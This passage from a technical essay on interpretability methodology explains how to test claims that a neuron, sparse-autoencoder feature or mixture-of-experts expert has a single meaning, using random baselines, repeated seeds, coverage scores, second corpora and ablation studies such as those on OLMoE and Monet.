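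The frozen-encoder version is a better comparison for a claim about what a component responds to, because each feature has a random encoder direction and learns only its threshold and decoder direction. It did much worse, with about 30% of the sampled features scoring above 0.7, but that rate would still give about 22,000 such features out of 73,728. One feature in a partly frozen autoencoder got the description "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". A tester could make a random dictionary look convincing by showing only a few good examples.

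Using only the best feature for each concept narrowed the gap further. The fully trained autoencoder and the version with a frozen decoder both classified 70% of examples correctly, and the version with a frozen encoder classified 65% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The same applies to neurons, so for a fair baseline the tester has to search as many random directions as neurons.

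### When one training run is enough

A claim about one model, such as "this expert in OLMoE responds to scheduled events", doesn't need a second training run, because the model is fixed and the uncertainty comes from the choice of words and sentences. But a claim that routing makes neurons cleaner is about every model that developers could train with that architecture, so each trained model is a single observation, however many neurons the tester measures in it. Treating those neurons as independent evidence would be the same mistake as counting sentences as if they were words.

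Suppose a mixture-of-experts model scores 0.70, a dense model scores 0.62, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each architecture, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.03, and the same gap would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Two runs are too few to measure this variation precisely, but they can reveal a large problem. In the study by Gopinath and colleagues, one score fell by a factor of eight with a new random seed.

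Experts start with random weights, so a role may go to a different expert in the second run. The tester therefore repeats the whole search and scores the new top-scoring expert on words that weren't used in the search. Training a large model twice is usually too expensive, so researchers may retrain small models or compare several existing ones, as Herbst and colleagues did. Existing models also differ in training data and tokenizer, which could affect the scores.

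Retraining the analysis tool takes much less compute than retraining the model, but it tests only whether the features depend on the tool's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A feature that appears in just one autoencoder is weak evidence about the model. Even a feature that appears in all of them might be absent from a second Llama trained from scratch.

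## Searching for a second meaning

Comparisons with shuffled labels, matched words and untrained models help establish that a component really responds to a category, but a component that passes them all can still respond to something else. No number of month names can prove that a neuron responds only to months, so the tester has to try to refute the claim by searching for a second meaning. For example, a handful of surnames that reliably activate the neuron would disprove the claim.

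### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

If a neuron labelled "months" also responds to surnames, the label is too narrow, because it fits only part of what activates the neuron. A label is too broad if the neuron responds to only some of what the label covers, such as months in citations but not in stories.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, checked for both errors in a feature for Arabic script, which came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer transformer. They reported that the feature had high specificity (the text is usually in Arabic script when the feature is active) and high sensitivity (the feature is usually active when the text is in Arabic script). They contrast such features with a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Arabic script suits the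 test well because a program can recognise it from the characters alone, so nobody has to judge each example.

Specificity in this sense is what earlier sections called precision, whereas Gale and colleagues used the word to mean the share of other inputs that leave a unit inactive.

Low sensitivity is less serious. One of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders had more than a hundred features that responded to "the" in different contexts. Each feature misses most occurrences of the word but may still have a single meaning that a narrower label would capture.

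### Scores that miss a second meaning

Many common scores can detect only one of the two errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. In a test on six pictures, the neuron is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
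| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, and recall is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. If a neuron responds to dogs and cats, a tester who looked only at recall would accept "dog" and miss the response to cats, while one who looked only at precision would accept "animal", which is too broad.

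Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for any score. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the positive labels, which makes a correct label too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly doubles the original number of positive labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on simulated neurons and on real ones in image and language models. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. Only five of 18 scores passed: F1, overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

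The missing-labels test matters most when searching for a second meaning. Suppose that time words and spices each make up 0.5% of a text, and that a neuron has an activation of 1 for both and zero for everything else. With the label "time words", its mean activation is 1 inside the category and 0.005 outside. The difference is 0.995, almost the maximum, even though half of the neuron's activity is on spices. Informedness is also 0.995, so a tester who uses it to correct for an unbalanced sample needs another score to look for a second meaning, such as F1, which is 0.67 here because precision is only 50%.

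A neuron with two meanings can pass with an excellent score. If the second meaning accounts for 5% of the neuron's active tokens and the label fits all the others, F1 can be as high as 0.97. The tests can also detect the second meaning only if it occurs in the data. It won't occur if a language model has written the examples from the label, because a model asked to illustrate "time words" wouldn't write a sentence about spices. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on generated examples. The warning applies to the trigger-target test by Herbst and colleagues, which could show that experts respond to sentences that match their labels, but not that they respond only to those sentences.

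### Sampling the whole range of activation

Labels usually come from the strongest responses, so a tester can look for a second meaning in the weaker ones. The tester records the component's activation on a large sample of ordinary text, divides the range of activations into bands, and draws random examples from each band. Someone who can't see the activations then judges which examples fit the label. Neurons in gated layers can have large negative activations, so their bands should extend below zero.

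Suppose a neuron labelled "months" is active on 10,000 tokens out of a million:

| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Share of total activation | Tokens that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 9 | 6% | 98% |
| 4 to 8 | 900 | 5.5 | 35% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 3,000 | 2 | 42% | 15% |
| 0 to 1 | 6,000 | 0.4 | 17% | 5% |

Months account for only 34% of the neuron's total activation and 14% of the tokens on which it is active, even though the label fits almost all of the 100 strongest examples.

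A label's coverage is the share of activity it accounts for. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses a similar score for small networks trained on artificial data with 50 clusters: the share of a neuron's activation energy that comes from the cluster in which the neuron specialises. The score is 1 if all the energy comes from that cluster and 0.02 if it comes equally from all 50. Energy usually means the sum of squared activations, which gives strong responses more weight. Squaring the averages in the table would raise the coverage of "months" from 34% to about 54%, so testers have to report which weighting they used.

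Coverage doesn't require a complete list of features, unlike the score r that Jermyn and colleagues used. If spices activate the neuron, they lower the coverage of "months" even if the tester never thought to test for them.

When a label has low coverage, the tester still needs to find out what the rest of the activity is. One way is to remove every example that fits the label, then cluster the remaining examples or read those that activate the neuron most strongly. If they are mostly surnames, the neuron has a second meaning, but if they have nothing in common, they may be interference from features stored in nearly the same direction. For expert 37 in OLMoE, removing the days of the week would leave "Christmas", "Olympic" and "rugby", so a tester who had settled on "weekdays" would have to look for a new label.

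The sample has to be large enough to show a pattern. Suppose a second meaning accounts for 2% of the activity, and the tester draws examples in proportion to their activation. With 149 examples, there is a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the second meaning, but a single odd example looks like noise. The same chance of drawing at least three requires 313 examples. Herbst and colleagues based each label on 20 examples, all from the top of the activation range.

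Adding random examples to the top ones doesn't solve this. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common design that mixes the two equally, using 25 examples from the top 0.2% of responses and 25 drawn at random from the whole dataset. Correlation passed the extra-labels test on ordinary samples, where it fell for 99.9% of real neurons, but with this design it fell for only 60%. A label broadened from 1% of inputs to 2% still fits all the top examples and will probably fit none of the 25 random ones.

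### Testing on a different corpus

A sample can cover the full range of activation and still miss a meaning that rarely occurs in the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the text. The researchers gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels. BERT's last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

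On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In its top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label that was wrong for the other two datasets.

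Two annotators then looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list came from a neuron or was random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists from neurons and in four of the 29 random lists. In another 11 random lists, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't, which shows how readily people see a theme in ten sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. That average probably covers far fewer than 25 neurons, because the 25 lists are the total across four datasets.

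Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The top sentences therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Neighbouring sentences also tend to be similar, so sentences from the same part of a region often share a theme, whatever the direction represents. Random directions produced patterns in 27 of 33 lists, as often as neurons did.

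These neurons are coordinates of the hidden state. The problem may be milder for neurons inside a feed-forward layer, which are somewhat more likely to align with features. Each dataset's top ten sentences are also the highest only relative to that dataset. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the rest, all ten of one dataset's top sentences activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other. To find out whether a second pattern is as strong as the first, the tester should apply the same activation threshold to both corpora.

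They also tracked word frequencies across a neuron's whole activation range. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 6% had a steady trend in the same direction in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. If trends in the two datasets were unrelated, about 3% would agree by chance, so some patterns carry over to new text, but most don't.

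The second corpus should differ from the first in ways that matter for the label. For a neuron labelled "months", more news articles would add little. Program code, legal documents, chat logs and text in other languages would be more likely to reveal a second meaning.

### Near-miss negatives

Near-miss negatives test whether a label is too broad. They are passages that fit the label, or nearly fit it, but don't activate the component. Suppose an expert receives month names only in the dates of academic citations. If a tester takes ten such passages and ten random ones, the label "month names" fits all ten citations and none of the random passages, so F1 is 1. If the tester replaces the random passages with ten that mention a month in a story, the label fits all 20. Recall, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the expert, drops to 50%, and F1 drops to 0.67.

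Lasy and colleagues used near misses to describe experts. For each feature linked to an expert, they collected passages in which the feature was active, including both passages where the router chose the expert and "hard negatives" where it didn't. They then asked a language model to describe what distinguished the two sets. If the feature responds to opening brackets, for example, the comparison might show that the expert receives only those that follow a function name.

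The negative passages used to score the descriptions, however, were a random sample of those in which the router never chose the expert. Such passages are easier to reject than hard negatives, so the scores don't measure how well the descriptions rule out near misses.

### Counting an expert's meanings

Lasy and colleagues estimated how many meanings an expert has, not just whether it has a second one. They observe that the narrow topics in text, such as anatomy or diseases, far outnumber the experts in a layer, so the topics have to be divided among the experts somehow. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that each expert handles similar topics, such as branches of medicine, and the superposed specialisation hypothesis is that each expert handles unrelated ones.

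They give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference, just as sparse features can share neurons. Load balancing may also split a subject's tokens among experts when a training batch covers only a few subjects. This second reason is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably contain thousands of documents, unless the balancing applied to smaller parts of each batch.

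To compare the hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state into features and measured how each feature affects the router. An expert's margin for a token is

m = (its router score) − (the K-th highest score among the other experts)

where K is the number of experts that process each token. The router chooses the expert if m is positive. For every active feature, they estimated how much the margin would fall without it. They ranked features by their average positive contribution on tokens that the expert received, minus the same average on tokens that it didn't. Each feature could belong to only one expert.

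The researchers kept the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert. A language model described each feature from the examples that activated it most, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The number of groups among an expert's 20 features estimates how many topics the expert covers. This number averaged 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. According to the researchers, a single coherent domain would give 1, and 20 features assigned at random to 50 equal groups would give about 16.6. They conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence but cover many unrelated topics.

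#### What the count depends on

The prediction of 1 is too low for a fair test. In both models, an average expert processes one in eight tokens, and a domain that large would probably cover about an eighth of the 50 groups, or about six. For example, an expert for all of medicine might have features in separate groups for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. The observed counts are still well above six, so they favour the superposed hypothesis, but less decisively than a comparison with 1 suggests.

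The number of groups also affects the result. With ten groups, chance would give 8.8, and no expert could score above 10. With 200, chance would give 19. The researchers chose about 50 using a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, but they don't report the count for other numbers of groups.

If the groups were unequal in size, random features would fall into fewer of them. For example, if two large groups together held half of the features and the other 48 shared the rest equally, 20 random features would fall into about 11 groups, which is what the researchers observed. The experts would then be no more thematically coherent than random sets of features. A permutation test could settle this by shuffling the features among the experts and counting the groups again.

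The rule that each feature belongs to one expert probably raises the topic count. OLMoE sends every token to eight experts, so a feature for medical text might help several of them. The rule assigns it only to the expert with the highest score, so the others' lists must be filled with other features. The researchers introduced the rule to isolate what distinguishes the experts, which makes sense for writing descriptions but less so for counting topics. They don't report the count without the rule.

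The autoencoder is another source of uncertainty. It left 22% of the variance in the hidden state unexplained in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with 0.7% in layer 3. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b were least accurate in layer 16, where a classifier predicted routing less well from their features than from the hidden state's own coordinates. A different autoencoder might also produce different features, as Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the random seed. Splitting one concept into several similar features would lower the count, while vague or inconsistent descriptions could raise it by putting related features in different groups.

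Finally, the count gives all 20 features equal weight. Let w be the share of an expert's activity that belongs to each group. An effective number of groups is

N = 1 / Σ w²

If one group accounts for 81% of the activity and 19 others for 1% each, the plain count is 20 but N is only 1.5. Such an expert would have one main meaning and a long tail of minor ones, but its plain count would be the same as that of an expert that divides its work evenly among 20 groups.

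#### Other evidence for mixed experts

The researchers chose expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random, and its description is harder to explain away. It lists words for injuries such as "bruised", words for electronic components such as "diode", the ends of brand names, and punctuation in code and citations. No reasonable grouping would put bruises and diodes together. But both kinds of word are rare in ordinary text, so they can account for only a small part of what the expert processes, and punctuation probably accounts for much more.

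Lasy and colleagues also compared routing across 16 sources of text, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, using about ten million tokens. For most pairs of expert and source, enrichment was close to 1, though a few experts received far more than their share of code or scientific papers. If an expert processes one in eight tokens, its enrichment can't exceed 8, even if it receives every token from a source. The results are good evidence against the idea that each expert handles one kind of document, but they provide little evidence about whether experts specialize in categories that occur in every source, such as verbs or closing brackets.

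If single experts are mixed, a sequence of experts may be more specific. Ye and colleagues recorded each token's path, meaning the experts that process it, through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths included a group of words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in all three languages, and a group of brand names such as Adidas and McDonald's. They conclude that the path is the natural unit to interpret. But testers also need to search paths for second meanings, which is harder than searching single experts. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, even if the tester records only the top expert in each, so most paths that occur at all will have few tokens, and a short list can easily seem to have one meaning.

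*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also uses features from sparse autoencoders. It introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how much experts specialise by meaning. The index didn't rise or fall steadily during training, and it didn't keep rising as models got better at predicting text, so a good model need not have highly specialised experts. As with other measures of specialisation, a high value would not rule out a second meaning in a particular expert.

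### Why OLMoE's experts look simple in one study and mixed in another

Herbst and colleagues found that one sentence describes most OLMoE experts well, while Lasy and colleagues found many unrelated topics in them. The corpus is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both teams used text from the Pile, a large public collection. Both also studied layer 15, which contains the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, one of the clearest examples of an expert with a single task. Yet the average expert in that layer had features in 10.8 groups.

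The two studies differ mainly in which activations they sampled. Herbst and colleagues ranked passages by the size of the expert's weighted output at its strongest token and based each label on 20 of the top passages. In a sample of two million tokens, an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000, so a label that fits those 20 peaks can still fit few of the other tokens. Lasy and colleagues counted every token that the router sent to the expert, however small the expert's output.

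They also applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to their own sample. On OLMoE, the method's average F1 was 0.31, lower than the 0.34 they got by listing the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert. For 19% of the experts, the method's description was so narrow that it scored zero. Their own descriptions, which could list several meanings, scored 0.60.

The gap between 0.31 and the original scores above 0.8 exaggerates the disagreement, because the test sets had different proportions of positive examples. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative passages for each expert, and Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85. Suppose a label fits 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones. Its F1 would be 0.80 on the first set and 0.55 on the second. The scoring instructions also differed. Herbst and colleagues let the scoring model accept a rough fit, while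 Lasy and colleagues required the context to match and warned it against false positives. These differences could account for much of the gap, so the lower score doesn't prove that the original labels were bad descriptions of the strongest outputs.

The two findings are compatible because an expert can receive tokens from many subjects, have little effect on most of them, and write a large output mainly when a LaTeX bracket needs closing. Herbst and colleagues expect this of what they call task experts, which may receive tokens from any subject but consistently promote the same few tokens. Such an expert could be monosemantic in its strongest outputs but not in its routing.

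The weaker outputs may also matter. Thousands of moderate outputs could affect the model's predictions more than 20 large ones, and if they promote unrelated words, the expert has more than one function. To check this, a tester could divide the tokens for each expert in layer 15 into ten bands by the size of the expert's output, then score the published labels in every band with the same instructions and the same proportion of positive examples. The labels would describe the experts as a whole if the scores stayed high down to the bands that contribute little to the total output, but only their largest outputs if the scores collapsed below the top band.

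## Removing or steering the component

A component can respond to a category without affecting the model's output. Suppose a neuron is active only on month names, but its output weights are almost zero. It could pass all the tests described so far, yet the model would make the same predictions without it. To find out whether the response matters, the tester has to intervene by changing the component's activity while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. The trigger-target test by Herbst and colleagues did not do this and only estimated each expert's contribution to a word's score.

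### Ablation, forced activation and rewriting

Ablation sets the component's response to the same value for every input, usually zero or the component's average. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in an image classifier and found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. They warn that a value the unit rarely takes would probably harm the network whatever the unit represents. Zero can be such a value for a neuron that is at about 5 on most text and rises to 6 on month names. Setting this neuron to zero removes both its response to months and a constant that later layers may rely on, while setting it to 5 removes only the response to months.

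In forced activation, the reverse of ablation, the tester raises the neuron's activation on text unrelated to months and checks whether month names become more probable. To force an expert, the tester raises its router score until the layer selects it. Forcing shows whether the component can produce the effect, while ablation shows whether the model needs the component. If other neurons do the same job, removing one may change nothing, but forcing it may still make month names more probable. The forced value should stay within the neuron's normal range. An expert's output may be meaningless on tokens it never normally receives, so instead of forcing the router to select it, the tester can add the expert's average output on month names.

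The tester can also replace an expert's output with its output on another input. For example, the tester can run the model on "The day after Monday is" and replace the expert's output at "Monday" with its output at "Friday" in "The day after Friday is". If the prediction moves from "Tuesday" towards "Saturday", the expert's output carries information about which day it is. If the prediction only becomes less certain, the model uses the output for something else.

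### When the router finds a replacement

When a tester removes an expert, the router can replace it with another, whereas a neuron set to zero stays at zero. Suppose a layer runs two experts per token and rescales their weights to sum to 1. If the router scores experts A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1.9 for a token, A and B run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

If the tester sets A's output to zero after the router has chosen, the layer outputs only B's contribution, still multiplied by 0.27. If the tester blocks A before the choice, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, B's weight rises to 0.52 and C also runs, with a weight of 0.48. If C's output is a good substitute for A's, the prediction hardly changes, and the tester may wrongly conclude that A had no role. If C's output is unsuitable, it causes some of the damage to the prediction. Zeroing A therefore measures what A contributes, while blocking it measures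 how well the model performs once the router has replaced A.

Both methods also change the hidden state that later layers receive, so later routers may select different experts. The tester can exclude the effect of this rerouting by recording which experts those routers select in the intact model and imposing the same selections during the ablation.

Rerouting causes a similar problem in unlearning (training a model to lose certain knowledge). According to *GRIP* (2026), standard methods can train the router to bypass the experts that hold the knowledge while leaving it intact in their weights. Anyone who can force the model to use those experts can then recover the knowledge. A drop in performance after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the experts have changed.

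### What to compare the damage with

Removing any active expert may do some harm, so the tester needs a comparison expert from the same layer that runs about equally often on the test prompts and writes outputs of about the same size. Suppose the router sends 60% of time words to the expert labelled "time". In a layer that runs eight of 64 experts on each word, an average expert receives 12.5%. Removing the labelled expert would then do 4.8 times as much total harm as removing an average one, even if the harm per affected word were the same. In a model with very many experts, a randomly chosen one may not run on the test prompts at all, so removing it would have no effect.

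A heavily used expert may have no match. The tester can then restrict the comparison to tokens that both experts process.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses different controls. For each factual question, its method finds experts that seem to hold the answer by comparing languages in which the model answers correctly with languages in which it doesn't. The controls remove either the same number of random experts or experts that the method found for a different question. Removing the question's own experts did much more damage than either control, and left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Removing a different question's experts did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. This shows that the method wasn't simply picking experts that every question needs, though it doesn't guarantee that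 the control experts were equally active.

#### Two experts at the same token

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four routing statistics predict which experts matter in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics were how often an expert runs, the size of its activations, how much they vary, and its average routing weight when selected. At each of 200 positions in Wikipedia text, they separately set the outputs of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts at that token to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

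They repeated this for every statistic in five layers of each model, which gave 60 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, removing the higher-ranked expert did not do reliably more damage in any of them. Ranking experts by their routing weight at that token did slightly better, but only in OLMoE's last layer, where the average difference in damage was 0.23 standard deviations.

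Redundancy explains part of this. In the OLMoE layers that Engmann and colleagues tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by at most about 8%. In layer 15, the last one, removing two lowered it by 14% and removing seven by 35%. A specialist in an early layer could therefore look useless in an ablation test, because almost any expert there does. But they measured only the prediction at the position where they removed the expert, so the test would miss any effect that an expert's output at "Monday" has several words later.

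The study also doesn't test labels. An expert's preference for time words might predict how much removing it harms the model's predictions on those words, even if its overall activity doesn't predict the effect of removal. The same design could test this by comparing the labelled expert, at each time word, with another active expert whose output is about as large.

### The component-by-category table

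The results belong in a table with a row for each component and a column for each category. If each component serves only its own category, only the diagonal should change. In this invented example, the numbers show how many percentage points the model's accuracy falls in predicting the next word:

| Component removed | After time words | After place names | After numerals | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
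| Expert A, labelled "time" | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Expert B, labelled "places" | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expert C, labelled "numerals" | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Average of 20 experts matched to A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Removing expert A has a strong and specific effect. Removing an equally active expert lowers the score on time words by two points, so about ten of the 12 points lost by removing A need another explanation. If removing each of the 20 matched experts lowers the score by less than 12 points, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Removing expert C does the most damage in its own category, numerals, but it does nearly as much in every other category, so a tester who looked only at numerals would mistake C for a specialist.

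The last column can also reveal a second meaning outside the listed categories. If time words make up 2% of ordinary text, A's effect on them should account for a drop of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 points in that column, close to the 0.3 in the table. If the drop were 1 point instead, about three quarters of it would come from other words, and the tester would have to find out which.

Some studies test the effect of removing neurons only on the tasks those neurons were selected for. Zhou and colleagues, for example, set to zero the 10% of neurons that contributed most to code. In all six of their models, the scores on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less. Removing an equal number of the least important neurons lowered the scores by less than five points. That comparison is weak, because the neurons that contribute most to code may include many that the model needs for any text, and the models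 were not tested on other tasks.

Their results for Chinese also depend on the format of the prompts used to select the neurons. In three models, removing neurons selected on Chinese multiple-choice questions reduced scores on two Chinese exams to between 27% and 47%, while removing those selected on free-form Chinese text left scores between 46% and 77%. Part of the damage therefore depends on the kind of task, not only on the language.

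### Selective units in image networks

In 2018, researchers already disagreed about whether selective components matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection. They measured each unit's class selectivity with the same formula as the CCMAS, which compares the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most with its mean for all other classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective units tended to increase error less. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more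 than others.

These figures measure accuracy over all classes together. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a unit that the network needs for only one of them can lower overall accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points at most. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing one unit tended to seriously damage accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. But Leavitt and Morcos note in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred. In the component-by-category table, such damage would appear off the diagonal.

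Redundancy also makes the results of removing units harder to interpret. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing single units gave results consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many at once showed selectivity to be mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of units during training instead of ablating them. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised average selectivity. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 20 and lose only about 2% in accuracy. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. In the penalised networks, the most selective combinations of units that the researchers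 could find had also become less selective, so the penalty hadn't just moved selectivity from single units into combinations.

So a network can learn selective units without depending on them, and selectivity alone is poor evidence that a unit matters to the network. This result doesn't carry over directly to monosemanticity, because all of these studies measured selectivity for whole classes. A unit that responds only to wheels has a single meaning, but its class selectivity would be low because cars, buses and bicycles all activate it.

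### Removing whole domains from Monet

Monet, a language model with 262,144 experts in each layer, provides one of the largest component-by-category tables. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MONET* that with so many small experts, each could be monosemantic. To save memory, each layer stores two sets of 512 parts and forms an expert from every pairing of a part from one set with a part from the other. Removing an expert deletes one pairing, but each of its two parts is still used in 511 other experts.

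Park and colleagues grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in the next-highest domain. About 32% of the experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter version met this threshold. The number per domain ranged from 11,045 for miscellaneous to 118,407 for history, counted over six groups of layers that share their routing. They then removed one domain's experts at a time and measured accuracy in all 14 domains.

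They did the same with three other models. No expert in OLMoE met the rule, so they removed the experts that each domain activated most. In a dense model with the LLaMA architecture, they suppressed an average of 6% of the neurons per domain. In Gemma 2, they suppressed features of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the average change in percentage points over the 14 domains, calculated from their results:

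| Model | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| LLaMA architecture | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2, compared with the model without the autoencoder | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2, compared with the model with the autoencoder | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Monet has by far the clearest diagonal, meaning that removing a domain's experts usually lowers accuracy most in that domain. Removing its biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%. Removing the history experts, of which there are three times as many, lowered biology accuracy by only 0.5 points. In four of the 14 domains, however, the removal did more damage in another domain. For example, removing the physics experts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in physics and 1.7 in chemistry.

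The comparison with Gemma 2 provides little evidence about how well the autoencoder's features separate domains, because suppressing them hardly changed the scores in any domain. Park and colleagues measured the drops in score relative to the model without the autoencoder, so the drops appear in every domain. They attribute this broad damage to the autoencoder's incomplete reconstruction of the activations, and inserting the autoencoder had indeed lowered the score by 3.9 points before they suppressed any features.

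#### Small effects and missing controls

Many of Monet's scores were close to guessing from the start. MMLU questions have four options, so random answers would get 25% right. Monet scored 25.3% in mathematics, and removing the mathematics experts lowered this to 22.2%. Losing its mathematical knowledge would at worst have reduced it to guessing, so nearly all of that fall must have another cause, such as chance or a new preference for certain wrong answers. In engineering, the fall of 4.1 points amounts to only six fewer correct answers out of 145 questions, and removing the business experts led to three fewer.

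Park and colleagues don't describe using separate questions to assign the experts and to measure the damage. If they used the same ones, an expert that responds to a single word in a single question could meet the rule by luck, and removing it would tend to affect that same question. The rule assigned 24,183 experts to engineering, or 167 for each question. Using half the questions to assign experts and the other half to measure the damage would remove this problem.

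The study also lacks a control that matches the activity of the removed experts. The history experts are a weak control for biology because the rule selects experts that run much less outside their own domain. A better control would be to remove unassigned experts that together receive as much routing weight on biology questions as the biology experts do. If that also lowered the score by 4.7 points, the biology experts would matter only because they are active.

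A second experiment gives stronger evidence that experts are separable by domain. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and removed the experts for one programming language at a time. They let the model try each problem up to 100 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. Guessing doesn't solve programming problems, so these scores could fall close to zero. Without the Python experts, the share of Python problems solved fell from 31.6% to 1.1%, while scores in the other five languages fell by 1.1 points on average. In their examples, the damaged model continued Python functions with a shell script or code resembling C. The effect varied between languages. JavaScript had the most experts, 175,082, but removing them lowered its score only from 30.4% to 21.3%.

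#### Separable or monosemantic

Park and colleagues removed thousands of experts at once, so these results don't show that any single expert is monosemantic. A group can be specific to biology even if each expert in it responds to several unrelated things within biology. The experts may also respond to words outside biology that rarely occur in exam questions, and the table would show no damage from losing those responses.

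Park and colleagues' published examples include such a case. They list expert 168,250 under biology, but the text it responds to most strongly includes parts of "tortoiseshell", "tortilla", "tortured", "couture" and "agriculture", along with the word "species". Spelling explains most of this list better than biology does. Another expert under the same heading responds mainly to plants, trees and animals, so the quality of the labels varies.

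The same problem affects their work on toxic text. They removed experts whose routing probability correlated with toxicity. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 93% to 77%, and left the average score on eight general benchmarks unchanged. Yet one of the experts they identified as toxic, which they labelled "Idiot", responds to the token "id" in both "idiots" and "idolatries".

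One could test expert 168,250 by removing it alone and comparing the model's predictions after "tortoise" and "tortilla" with those after other animals and foods. If the removal changed the predictions after both words but not after the other animals, the biology label would be wrong, even though the expert belongs to a group that the model needs for biology questions.

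## A published claim taken through the checks

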